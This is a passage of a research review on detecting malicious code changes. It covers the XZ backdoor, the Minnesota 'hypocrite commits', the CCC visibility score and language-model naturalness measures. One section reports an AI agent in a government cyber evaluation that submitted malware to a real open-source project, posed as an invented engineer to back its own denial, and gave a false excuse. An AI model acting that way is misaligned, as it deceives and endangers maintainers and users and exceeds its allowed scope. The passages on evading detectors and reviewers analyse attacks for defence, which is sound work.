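None of these studies gave professional analysts adversarially altered malware alongside unaltered malware. The sandbox game tested whether people recognise harm, and the review experiments tested whether they notice mistakes. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, by Yong Wong, Landen and others, reports interviews with expert analysts about malware that evades analysis, but interviews can't measure how often an analyst would notice a particular change.

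The sandbox game came closest to testing adversarial changes. It included two versions of the spyware zbot, and the researchers had repacked one of them with a tool that compresses program files. Malware authors do this to get past scanners that search for known patterns. The researchers also changed the antivirus results for the repacked version to show zero detections. More than 90% of the experts labelled each version correctly, including all 28 who had seen the misleading antivirus results. The neural network classified the repacked version as benign.

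However, the players were asked only whether the programs were malicious, not whether either had been altered. They also worked from reports of the programs' behaviour, which compression leaves largely unchanged. The repacked spyware did contain a visible trace of the alteration, non-standard section names that the compression tool had probably left, but 91% of the experts who labelled the file correctly never opened that part of the report.

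## Reported cases of malicious changes that met human reviewers

Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, sometimes receive malicious changes during their ordinary work. If they miss one, it can end up on many people's computers, whereas a reviewer who misses a flaw in an experiment loses nothing. Published accounts of three malicious changes are detailed enough to compare what people could see with what exposed each change.

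### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Freund's *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), posted to a security mailing list on 29 March, reported that the two latest releases of XZ Utils contained a backdoor, code that probably let an outsider into the system. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the first of these releases to late February, so the backdoored code had been publicly available for about a month before Freund's post.

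Freund found the malicious code in XZ while investigating a problem with logins, not while reviewing the project. Over several weeks, he had noticed that logins through SSH, the usual program for remote access, used too much processor time on a development version of Debian Linux, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. When he timed a failed login, it took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ's compression library and at first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but then he found the same code in the project's own releases.

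Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files, but a part it needed was only in the release packages. Hackaday concluded that looking at the repository reveals nothing wrong, which is nearly right. Freund noticed that version 5.6.0 did not use the new files in any test, so a reviewer could have asked what they were for. But unreadable test files are normal in a compression project, and an unused one is easy to explain. Reading the SSH program's code wouldn't have helped either, because the program doesn't use XZ itself. Several Linux distributions add a feature that loads the library.

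To other developers, the person who added the files would also have looked like an ordinary maintainer dealing with bug reports. The backdoor caused crashes and error reports in some configurations, and the committer made changes to work around them and discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund later used those discussions as evidence against the committer, because they made it less likely that an intruder had merely taken over the committer's computer.

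Other developers quickly stopped trusting anything the person had touched. Liguori (2024) judged that the culprit clearly had access to the key for signing XZ's releases, and advised against trusting even the older ones. A valid signature shows that a file comes from someone who holds the project's key, not that this person is honest. Delalande (2024) hoped that a recent series of Linux kernel patches involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. The patches had not changed, but reviewers could no longer rely on their author's reputation.

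Freund wrote that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. He examined the code closely only after slow logins had made him suspicious, much like the malware analysts who turn to the code when a program behaves unexpectedly. Most distributions that had adopted the affected versions had included them only in pre-releases.

### The "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers patches that seemed to improve the code but were designed to introduce flaws. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits". They later said they had sent five, from two invented accounts, according to an LWN article quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

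Kernel maintainers usually receive a patch by email, with the changed lines marked and an explanation from the sender. Unlike people who looked at XZ's repository, they could see the whole change. The false identities hid the university's involvement, and a small fix from a stranger is routine in a project as large as Linux.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board found that none of the buggy code reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This does not show that maintainers recognised each flaw, because they can also refuse a patch that seems unnecessary or leave it unanswered. There were also too few patches to estimate how often maintainers accept flawed ones. Even if all five had been flawed and maintainers had examined each one independently, a 45% acceptance rate would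 still produce five refusals about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

The researchers revealed the deception in their own paper, which Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* dates to February 2021. The Linux Foundation asked for a full account of the flawed patches and for the paper's withdrawal. The researchers apologised. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department called the project "inappropriately designed" and apologised for the concern and extra work it had caused.

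There was a scientific reason for the secrecy. Reviewers in Braz and colleagues' experiment did far better when told to look for security problems, so a test that maintainers expect wouldn't show how they review on a normal day. That doesn't justify testing volunteers without their agreement, particularly on software that so many people use. Researchers could ask maintainers to consent to a test at an unannounced time, and arrange for someone senior to stop any flawed patch that a maintainer accepts. The maintainers would be a little more alert than usual, but that seems acceptable.

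The affair also led to what was probably a large false alarm. In April 2021, researchers at the university submitted new patches from a separate project on finding bugs automatically. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, took them for another deception and asked developers to stop accepting the university's patches and to re-examine its earlier ones. According to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*, the university had submitted nearly 400 bug-fix patches since 2018. The advisory board soon said that the recent patches appeared to be in good faith, and Linux developers stopped removing most of the earlier ones.

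Kernel developers also argued over the wording of the accusation. On the kernel mailing list, Machek (2021) quoted a statement that commits from the university's addresses had been "submitted in 'bad faith'" to test whether reviewers would catch malicious changes. Kees Cook, another kernel developer, agreed that the statement should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly. The flawed patches had come from invented accounts, so a reviewer who distrusted the university's addresses would have suspected honest contributors and still missed those patches.

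### An AI agent and an open-source maintainer

The attacker in the third case was an AI agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated company network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agent, which ran Anthropic's model Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a real open-source project would give it a way into the network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes how the agent then tried to put malicious code into the project and used invented identities to press for its approval.

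The project was myNetwork, a network-scanning program. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent's pull request (a proposed code change) combined the malware with a working bug fix. The fix gave the maintainer a real reason to accept the request. In an illustration from AISI's technical report, transcribed by Willison (2026), the request is titled "Fix crash by adding fallback" and the agent says it has reviewed its own work.

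A bystander had already warned the human maintainer whom AISI's summary credits with catching the code. Reuters (2026) identified the bystander as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to. He wrote on the project's page that the request contained "a hidden malware dropper". The agent denied it and used a second account, under the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, to support the denial. In its summarised reasoning, the agent planned to post the second comment a few minutes after its rebuttal so that the two would look independent. It then thanked Brandt for her "independent verification".

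Demir told Reuters that these replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, also ran the code in an isolated environment. Both supported his suspicion. The agent meanwhile altered the request and claimed that the malicious code was accidentally left over from private testing. That excuse would be reasonable for a stray test file, which honest programmers do leave behind, but it is much less convincing for code that fetches malware. The maintainer eventually agreed with Demir and rejected the update "for security reasons".

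The accounts differ on what first made Demir suspicious. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that Demir recognised malicious instructions in a related bug report, tested them and then warned the maintainer. SC Media reports that he found the bug report while already investigating the pull request. If Gooding's order is right, the attacker's other activity exposed the code, and the pull request alone might have gone undetected for longer. Either way, AISI is right that the margin was narrow in some of these attempts and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. GitHub also held back the automatic checks on the pull request because it came from a first-time contributor, a precaution that would apply equally to harmless code.

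The agent also misjudged what was genuine. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that somebody had planted the project for the exercise. The researchers point out that a real developer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Participants in Quiring and colleagues' experiment similarly mistook an ordinary feature, unused type definitions, for a sign of fabrication.

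### Trust as part of plausibility

In each case, people had information besides the code. XZ's users relied on a committer who seemed to be maintaining the project. The Minnesota patches of April 2021 aroused suspicion largely because of earlier messages from other accounts. On myNetwork's page, the agent tried to outnumber the one person who had recognised the malware. A measure that takes only the program as input would give the same result before and after any of these changes in trust.

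Maintainers often have good reason to trust a contributor. Someone who has sent fifty sound patches can reasonably get a quicker review of the next one, and few projects could function if every change got the scrutiny that XZ received after Freund's message. But an attacker can earn or invent the evidence that supports this trust. Gooding argues that an AI agent could produce and coordinate the contributor histories and community feedback that maintainers rely on. She was writing for Socket, a security company with an interest in such warnings, but the agent had already invented a supportive user, and repeating that step across many projects would take little extra effort.

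We can't tell from these cases how much reviewers' trust in the sender mattered compared with the code, because no one sent the same patch from both a familiar account and an unknown one. That experiment would be fairly simple if maintainers agreed to it, and it would help separate the two effects.

### Why no detection rate follows

A backdoor that nobody has noticed can't appear in a case report. If people find 10 of 100 malicious changes, the public record contains 10 cases, all of them detected. It would contain the same 10 cases if there had been 1,000 changes and people had missed 990. The number of detections in published cases is therefore no evidence of the share of malicious changes that reviewers detect.

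This selection bias also affects which warning signs the cases reveal. Freund investigated XZ because the backdoor slowed logins and caused memory errors. Without these symptoms, the case might still be unknown. Published cases probably overrepresent changes with noticeable side effects, so a list of warning signs drawn from them will work best on attackers who make similar mistakes.

The other two cases are less affected, because their discovery did not depend on the reviewers. The Minnesota researchers knew what they had sent and could have reported an accepted patch. Unusual network traffic from one of its own systems alerted AISI, which had records of all 122 test runs, so it would probably have found the pull request even if the maintainer had accepted it. But these sources supply only a handful of reviewers' decisions, and they can be incomplete. The University of Minnesota told the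 advisory board that its otherwise comprehensive findings had missed an address from which a visiting student had sent four patches, and AISI was still auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have overlooked.

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the others in 8% or fewer. These figures measure how often a model attempts such an attack under those conditions. Because the outsiders were simulated too, a maintainer can't use the figures to estimate how often a person would accept the code.

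### Deceiving a person and deceiving a classifier

The senders in these cases needed people to accept a change, or at least not to question it, so they had good reason to work on their reputations and explanations. Someone who alters an Android app to get past a classifier usually has no maintainer to reassure and no conversation with the analyst, though they may control some of the context, such as the app's description in a store.

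A backdoor adds a function, and running it can have side effects that a user notices, such as the slow logins that drew attention to the XZ backdoor. Dead code inserted to mislead a classifier has no such effects because it never runs, so an analyst will more often have to find it in the file itself.

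## A rule-based score for how visible inserted code is

Soi and colleagues designed the Clarity Complexity Connection (CCC) score to measure how visible an attacker's added code is in an Android app. A score near 1 means that a human expert should spot the added lines easily, and a score near 0 means that they are almost invisible. The score follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows which lines the attacker added can calculate it by hand.

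### The three components

Clarity, C₁, stands for how obvious it is that somebody added the code. If the added lines include an explicit no-op, C₁ is 1. Otherwise it depends on the amount of code. For a function with s original lines and l inserted lines,

C₁ = eˡ / (eˡ + s)

where e is about 2.718. If the attacker changed several functions, C₁ is the average over them. Soi and colleagues chose the exponential because they think that a change seems to grow faster, to a person, than its number of lines.

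Complexity, C₂, stands for the work it takes to understand the added code. Connection, C₃, stands for how much that code shares with the function around it. Each takes one of a few fixed values, which are again averaged over the changed functions:

| Component | Value | What the inserted code contains |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity C₂ | 0 | Explicit no-ops or single API calls |
| | 0.33 | One function or one condition |
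| | 0.66 | A loop or a nested condition |
| | 1 | Recursion or a series of nested loops |
| Connection C₃ | 0 | No original variable, or a function that the original code never calls |
| | 0.5 | One original variable |
| | 1 | More than one original variable |

Soi and colleagues assume that complex and well-connected code is harder to spot, so both values enter the score in reverse:

CCC = 0.4 C₁ + 0.2 (1 − C₂) + 0.4 (1 − C₃)

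They gave clarity and connection larger weights because they regard a long row of no-ops, or a function that nothing calls, as a strong sign of manipulation. They gave complexity a smaller weight because, in their words, it "does not necessarily state anything about its nature".

### Three small examples

To demonstrate the score, Soi and colleagues took two tiny functions, one that adds two whole numbers and one that subtracts them. Each has two lines. They then made three different insertions, each time changing both functions in the same way:

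| Insertion | Lines | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit no-ops | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A loop with pointless arithmetic | 5 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.46 |
| A condition and an empty print call | 2 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

For example, the print call's score is 0.4 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.65. The formula reproduces all three published scores. The paper's summary table is confusing because it lists C₂ and C₃ for the loop and the print call under the headings 1 − C₂ and 1 − C₃, but the calculation in the appendix is correct.

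The loop adds the most lines but gets the lowest score, because it uses several of the function's own variables, which reduces the connection term to zero. Soi and colleagues describe the result as slightly tricky code that is not trivial to tell from the original. That seems generous, because the function only has to add two numbers, and the inserted loop repeats as many times as the sum the function then returns. A programmer might need a minute to work out what the loop does, but would probably wonder straight away why it is there.

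### Results on malicious apps

Soi and colleagues then altered about 1,000 malicious apps in three ways and ran them past a neural network that reads an app's sequence of instruction codes. Their simple no-op attack inserts explicit no-ops. The simple opcode attack adds four instructions to each method the network reads. Two of them set constants, and an optimiser picks the other two to make the app look less malicious. In the impossible-if attack, a condition with a fixed outcome replaces one of the constants. Recall is the share of malicious apps that the network still caught:

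| Version of the apps | CCC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 0.93 |
| Simple no-op | 1 | 0.45 |
| Impossible if | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Simple opcode | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The figures for the simple no-op attack are the least reliable. The paper's text gives a recall of 0.93 and three other results, all identical to those for the unmodified apps. This looks like a copying error, because the text also gives the fall in recall across the attacks as 48% to 69%, and a fall from 0.93 to the table's figure of 0.45 would match the low end of that range. The table's entry is also inconsistent. It lists an F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious), of 0.61, but its precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.45 would give 0.59.

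Soi and colleagues conclude that an attacker who faces both a detector and a human expert may do better with the impossible-if attack. The network detects more of the apps altered this way than with the simple opcode attack, but the CCC score is 0.07 lower. Both attacks have a C₁ of 0.82, for four lines added to methods that average 12, and Soi and colleagues set C₃ to 1 for both. The whole difference therefore comes from complexity (0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.07), and the conclusion depends on the assumption that a condition makes inserted code harder to spot. In the printed example, the inserted code sets a value to 1 and immediately checks whether it is 0. An analyst could easily find that stranger than four plain calculations.

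The C₃ value for the simple opcode attack is also doubtful. In the printed example, the four added lines use two registers (storage slots for values), one from the original function and one added by the attacker. By the rule for a single original variable, C₃ should be 0.5, which raises the score from 0.53 to 0.73. One could even argue that C₃ should be 0, which raises the score to 0.93, because the original register does not yet hold a value when the inserted code starts to use it, so the two pieces of code share no data.

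In a second experiment, Soi and colleagues varied how many instructions the simple opcode attack adds. As the number grew, recall fell and CCC rose, which they took as confirmation that more injected code means less recall and a higher score. The fall in recall is a real finding about the network. The rise in CCC is not a finding, because with C₂ = 0 and C₃ = 1 the formula shrinks to

CCC = 0.2 + 0.4 C₁

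and C₁ always goes up when l does. The experiment could not have come out any other way.

### Trying other numbers

The formula can be tested on insertions that the paper does not cover. Soi and colleagues wanted the same number of added lines to count for less in a long function than in a short one. The formula does have this property, but it almost disappears after a few lines:

| Original lines | Inserted lines | Inserted share | C₁ |
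|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 25% | 0.82 |
| 12 | 10 | 45% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.00 |

Ten inserted lines in a 1,000-line method score as more obvious than four lines that make up a quarter of a short one. C₁ passes 0.5 as soon as l exceeds the natural logarithm of s, so seven lines are enough in a method of 1,000 lines, and fourteen in a method of a million. The exponential makes C₁ reach its maximum sooner, although Soi and colleagues also argued that it would stop C₁ from getting there too quickly. A plain ratio of inserted to total lines would still be at 2% when C₁ has reached its maximum.

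The score does not measure whether inserted code is repetitive. One API call that uses no variables, added to a 12-line method, has a C₁ of 0.18 and a CCC of about 0.67. Ten such calls score almost exactly 1, whether they are identical or all different, although identical copies are much easier to recognise. For explicit no-ops, the score does not depend on quantity either. One no-op and a row of a thousand both score 1, although Soi and colleagues consider a long row far more suspicious.

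Averaging over functions also hides repetition and outliers. An attacker who puts the same four instructions into 5,000 methods gets the same score as one who puts them into a single method of average length, even though the first gives the analyst 5,000 chances to recognise the pattern. If 99 altered methods score 0.46 each and one, with ten unconnected calls, scores 1, the app scores 0.47, but that one method is enough to make an analyst who opens it suspicious.

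Transplanted code often arrives as whole new methods, but Soi and colleagues give no rule for counting original lines in a new method. If the count is zero, C₁ is 1 however short the method is. If the method also uses none of the app's own variables, CCC is at least 0.8. A self-contained settings screen copied from a genuine news reader would then rank among the most visible insertions. That ranking may be wrong, since a reverse engineer could easily leave such a screen unread.

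The CCC calculation excludes permissions and other manifest entries, so an attacker could add SMS access to a torch app without changing its score.

All of these calculations also require a list of the inserted lines. Researchers have that list for their own attacks, so they can use CCC to compare those attacks. A defender with an unfamiliar app would first have to find the lines, and the difficulty of finding them is what the score is supposed to measure.

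### Where the values come from

Soi and colleagues present CCC as a measure of how easily people detect no-ops, but no people took part in their evaluation. The steps for complexity and connection divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal parts. Nobody observed, for instance, that a loop is twice as hard to spot as a condition. Soi and colleagues base the weights on an argument about which signs are suspicious, and they say other weights would be possible.

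The choice of weights can change which of two insertions scores higher. For example, one insertion might be a single unconnected call in a 1,000-line method, and the other ten lines of plain arithmetic that use several original variables in a 12-line method. The call has almost no clarity and no connection, while the arithmetic has the maximum of both. Both score 0.60 because clarity and connection have equal weights. If clarity had a weight of 0.5 and connection 0.3, the call would score 0.50 and the arithmetic 0.70. Exchanging those two weights would reverse the order. Only an experiment with people could show which order is right.

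A more basic problem is that complexity concerns how hard code is to understand, and the reasoning behind connection largely concerns how hard it is to remove safely, rather than whether a person would notice it. A person can notice code without understanding it, and may become suspicious because it is hard to understand. The engineers who searched for hidden triggers in training data found the fixed dead code because they had seen it before in other samples, and none of the three components would capture that repetition.

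Soi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully evaluate the weights and have yet to extend the score to PDF files and Windows programs. They also want to try more detectors and attacks. They do not list the absence of human participants as a limitation, though they soon set out to address it.

### Attempts to test visibility on people

Soi and colleagues released the CCC paper as a preprint, and the computer-science index dblp lists no journal or conference version. Most of the team's later work on the subject went into a survey, which they described the following year in *Can You See It?* (Soi, Regano and colleagues, 2024), a poster for a conference on usable security. They planned to show short pieces of Java code to about 100 students and professionals, who would decide within a time limit whether each piece contained a no-op, then explain which part of the code led to their answer.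 The team wanted to know whether people detect more visible insertions more often, and cited the CCC paper for the notion of visibility. They had no results yet, but expected detection to increase with visibility, time and expertise.

Their sample code shows that even the answers counted as correct can be debatable. One function shifts a number to the left and combines it with another number, then undoes both steps. It returns the result of these operations, which cancel out unless the number is very large. The team classes the operations as useless on the grounds that the returned value does not depend on them, but a participant could reasonably answer that the calculation is used.

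The example without a no-op is tricky for a different reason. It decodes a list of numbers into the text "/storage/emulated/0", the path of a folder on Android phones. Every line contributes to the result, so "no" is the right answer. But malware authors often hide text this way, so a participant could well find the code suspicious. The survey would then have recorded a mistake about no-ops, even though the participant had made a sensible judgement about possible harm.

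*Junk code* (2024), the abstract of a seminar talk that December, appears to describe the finished study, since the design and much of the wording match. Experience in software development affected how well participants identified junk code, while experience in cybersecurity contributed little. Longer time slots did not help, because participants who found the junk code mostly found it early. The abstract gives no detection rates and does not mention CCC, so it does not show whether the insertions people found were the ones with higher scores.

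The result on time is still relevant to the complexity component, which Soi and colleagues introduced to reflect how quickly an expert can identify inserted code. They reasoned that loops and recursion take longer to follow. If that were the main obstacle, extra time should have helped people with the complicated snippets. It may have helped without the effect showing in the overall result, or even the longer slots may have been too short. But the finding fits better with the idea that people either notice something odd early on or do not notice it at all.

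Soi and colleagues may have been the first to score the visibility of no-ops in attacks on Android detectors, but research on obfuscation had already considered how to measure how well altered code blends in. *Pinpointing and Hiding Surprising Fragments* treats stealth, meaning how hard obfuscated code is to tell apart from ordinary code, as something that defenders want to measure separately from the obfuscation's strength. The talk summary in the University of Vienna's *Paper at the WASP workshop ESORICS 2023* (2023) defines stealth as the difficulty of working out which protection somebody has applied and to which parts of a program.

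In work on strength, Regano and Canavese (2025) protected a piece of code with several layers of obfuscation and report experimental evidence that objective metrics of the code correlate with the likelihood of a successful attack on it. Their result does not support CCC, because it concerns defeating a protection rather than noticing an insertion, but the same design could test CCC as a measure of visibility. Researchers would calculate the score for each insertion beforehand, have people search for the insertions in whole methods, and check whether they found the high-scoring ones more often. No published study appears to have done this.

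## Language-model and statistical measures of how natural code looks

A language model learns from a large collection of code which word or symbol usually comes next, and measures built on it give a worse score to code that departs from these patterns. Unlike the CCC score, these measures need neither a list of the added lines nor hand-chosen weights.

### Cross-entropy

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) conjectured that although programming languages allow great variety, the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical model should be able to predict them. For example, after `for(i=0;i<10`, nearly every programmer continues with `;i++)`.

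To measure how predictable code is, they used cross-entropy, which researchers had long applied to human language. For a piece of code s consisting of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, and a language model M,

H_M(s) = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p_M(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Here p_M is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 1 contributes 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds 1 bit. If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, they contribute 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, and the cross-entropy is the average, 2 bits per token. Researchers interpret a low value as a sign of natural code.

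Hindle and colleagues used n-gram models, which predict a token from only the few before it. A 4-gram model estimates the probability of a token after three others by counting how often all four occur in that order in its training code and dividing by how often the first three do. A sequence that never occurred there would get a probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal (negative log probability), so the model reserves a small probability for unseen sequences. If altered code contains a random variable name, that name is new to the model, and its surprisal depends largely on how much probability the model reserves.

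The team trained models on 90% of a collection of code or English text, tested them on the remaining 10%, and repeated this ten times with different splits. Cross-entropy for English was about 10 bits per token without context and just under 8 bits when the model used the preceding tokens. Ten Java projects were far more predictable, with cross-entropy below 2 bits in some cases.

Part of this predictability was specific to each project. When Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on the other nine, cross-entropy was always higher than on unseen code from the same project. The cross-entropy of a piece of code therefore depends on what the model was trained on, and benign code from an unfamiliar project can score as unnatural.

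An analyst might be able to spot transplanted code with a model trained only on the rest of the app. Such a model could score a transplanted settings screen as unusual, even if a model trained on thousands of apps scored it as ordinary. But most apps already contain libraries by other developers, and those would probably stand out too.

Shi and colleagues point out that the code of decompiled apps is already unnatural. A model trained on source code would give high values throughout such an app, whether or not anyone had altered it, so a defender would need to train the model on decompiled code.

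Averaging can also hide a short insertion. Suppose that an app has a million tokens that each contribute 3 bits to the total cross-entropy, and an attacker adds 100 very strange tokens that each contribute 10 bits. The app's average rises from 3 to 3.0007 bits per token. A defender can calculate cross-entropy for each method separately, but an app has thousands of methods, and many benign ones will have high values.

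### Inserted code that passes the check

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, used cross-entropy to check whether code they had altered still looked natural. They wanted to know whether systems that detect security flaws relied on irrelevant features. They tried ten kinds of change that leave a flaw in place, including new names, inserted code that never runs, and an extra function with a call to it. On one of their two datasets, the changes lowered the detectors' accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

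Risse and Böhme calculated the cross-entropy of a set of C functions before and after each kind of change. Their 2-gram model predicted each token from the one before it. Cross-entropy rose only when they renamed function parameters to random tokens. For every other change, including the insertion of unexecuted code, it stayed about the same or fell. They concluded that these changes produce code about as natural as the original. (Their main text says that none of the changes made the code less natural, but their appendix lists the renaming as an exception.)

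People can react to dead code quite differently from a 2-gram model. The engineers who searched for hidden triggers in training data found most of it. A 2-gram model can capture that an opening bracket usually follows the word "if", but not that the condition is always false or that the block has nothing to do with the rest of the function. It will rate inserted code as natural as long as the code consists of common pairs of tokens.

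In one of the changes, which shows how little the check can require, Risse and Böhme copied code from their training set into functions as a comment. Their model was apparently trained on that set too, so if it also processed comments, it had already been trained on every pair of tokens within the copied code.

*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) reports a different result for inserted dead code. The researchers added code that prints "fail" if a random number is negative, which never happens. They found a clear difference in perplexity (2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy) between the altered and clean code. The dead code disrupted naturalness more than a single-token trigger did.

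They also found that dead code left by programmers in clean functions was more natural than inserted dead code, because it usually suited its context. This comparison used only 20 snippets per group, but it suggests how an attacker could avoid raising perplexity. Code that prints "fail" for no reason is a crude insertion, but an attacker who chose a piece of a real program to suit the surrounding function might get a score close to that of dead code left by programmers.

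### Comparing altered code with the original

Le-Cong and colleagues tested cross-entropy against human judgement, using code changes that developers had already labelled as natural or unnatural. They first calculated the cross-entropy of the altered code by itself. Natural changes produced higher values than unnatural ones, the opposite of what should have happened if cross-entropy matched the developers' judgement.

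The reason was that the cross-entropy of the altered code mostly reflected how predictable the original had been. For the models they tried, the correlation between the values before and after a change was between 0.96 and 0.99. For example, an awkward change might raise the cross-entropy of a very ordinary method from 2.0 to 2.2 bits, while a harmless change might raise that of an unusual method from 4.0 to 4.04. Ranking the changes only by the cross-entropy of the altered code would make the harmless one seem more unnatural.

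Le-Cong and colleagues therefore proposed Relative Naturalness Changes (RNC), which divides the increase by the starting value:

RNC(T) = (H_M(b′) − H_M(b)) / H_M(b)

Here b is the original code, T is the change, and b′ = T(b) is the altered code. In the example, the awkward change has an RNC of 0.10 and the harmless one has an RNC of 0.01. A negative RNC means the change made the code more predictable.

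They then calculated how well each measure separated unnatural changes from natural ones. The table gives the AUC, for which guessing would yield 0.5:

| Language model | Cross-entropy of altered code | RNC |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| BLOOM | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| CodeLlama | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Dividing by the starting value helped somewhat. When they used the plain difference in cross-entropy instead, the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.63.

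An AUC below 0.5 means a measure gets the order wrong more often than right. Reversing the order for CodeLlama's cross-entropy would give an AUC of 0.60, slightly better than RNC with GPT-Neo, but the reversed rule isn't sensible because it would treat predictable code as unnatural. It probably scores better only because the unnatural changes happened to involve more predictable methods.

RNC improved with more capable models, and all four are now several years old, so a current model might do better than 0.7. But disagreement among the developers limits what any score could achieve. When they split three to two, RNC did not differ significantly between changes the majority called natural and those the majority called unnatural. The AUC of 0.7 appears to cover only changes on which at least four of the five developers agreed, so it describes the easier cases.

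Le-Cong and colleagues also rescaled RNC so that the smallest value in their data became 0 and the largest became 1, and they call the result the probability that a change is unnatural. Rescaling doesn't affect the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a rescaled value of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance that the change is unnatural, and adding one extreme change to the data would shift the values of the others.

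Le-Cong and colleagues also tested whether RNC could help select training data by retraining a program-repair tool with altered programs added to its training set. Adding the 20% that RNC ranked as most natural raised the share of exactly correct repairs on unaltered code from 73.0% to 80.3%, while adding all of them lowered it to 61.0%. However, the full set was five times as large, and the researchers suspect that repeated bug patterns caused the decline. They did not test a random 20%, which would have shown whether the ranking made a difference.

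### What an AUC of 0.7 means for a defender

When one unnatural and one natural change are picked at random, RNC with CodeLlama scores the unnatural one higher 70% of the time. To raise alarms, a defender also has to choose a threshold. Le-Cong and colleagues don't report how many changes RNC catches at any threshold, so the following figures are illustrative.

Suppose that a score catches 70% of altered programs and wrongly flags 30% of unaltered ones, which is about the best balance that an AUC of 0.7 allows. Suppose also that one program in 1,000 is altered. Among 100,000 programs, the results would be:

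| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unaltered | 29,970 | 69,930 | 99,900 |

The probability that a flagged program is altered is then

70 / (70 + 29,970) ≈ 0.0023

so about one alarm in 430 is right. Even if an analyst spent only 30 seconds on each alarm, finding one altered program would take more than three and a half hours on average. Half a minute would probably be too short to recognise the alteration anyway.

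Raising the threshold reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make the method reliable. If the scores of altered and unaltered programs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of unaltered programs catches about 6 of the 100 altered ones. About one alarm in 180 would then be correct.

These calculations also assume that RNC detects alterations as well as it detects changes that developers dislike, but an attacker can alter a program without making it less readable or breaking a convention. RNC needs the original code, which a malware analyst usually doesn't have.

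### Repetition can make code look more natural

Cross-entropy can give the wrong answer even for one of the most obvious signs of manipulation, a long row of identical calls. Suppose that a method has 100 tokens with an average cost of 3 bits. An attacker adds ten identical calls of ten tokens each. The first call is unfamiliar and costs 4 bits per token. By the second, the model has the first as context and can predict the rest by copying it, so each repeat costs only 0.2 bits per token. The total for the method is

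100 × 3 + 10 × 4 + 90 × 0.2 = 358 bits

spread over 200 tokens, or about 1.8 bits per token. With different numbers of calls, the result changes as follows:

| Identical calls added | Total bits | Tokens | Bits per token | RNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 340 | 110 | 3.09 | +0.03 |
| 2 | 342 | 120 | 2.85 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 358 | 200 | 1.79 | −0.40 |
| 100 | 538 | 1,100 | 0.49 | −0.84 |

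Adding one call makes the method score as slightly less natural than the original, but adding two or more makes it score as more natural. A person would probably ignore one odd call but question ten in a row. Comparing the altered code with the original, which helped RNC elsewhere, doesn't help here because the repeated calls lower the value only for the altered code.

A value of 0.2 bits corresponds to a probability of about 0.87. The bit values in this example are invented, but experiments with ordinary text support the assumption about repeats. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that a sentence becomes more probable as it recurs in a language model's input, and that even sentences of random tokens rise from a probability near 0 to a probability near 1. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes a common explanation that models learn during training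 to copy tokens from their context.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that repetition raised a sentence's probability more if the sentence was already likely, which would make the effect weaker for a strange call than for an ordinary one. But the experiments with random tokens showed a much stronger effect on unlikely sentences, and the researchers suggest that a difference in model size may explain this.

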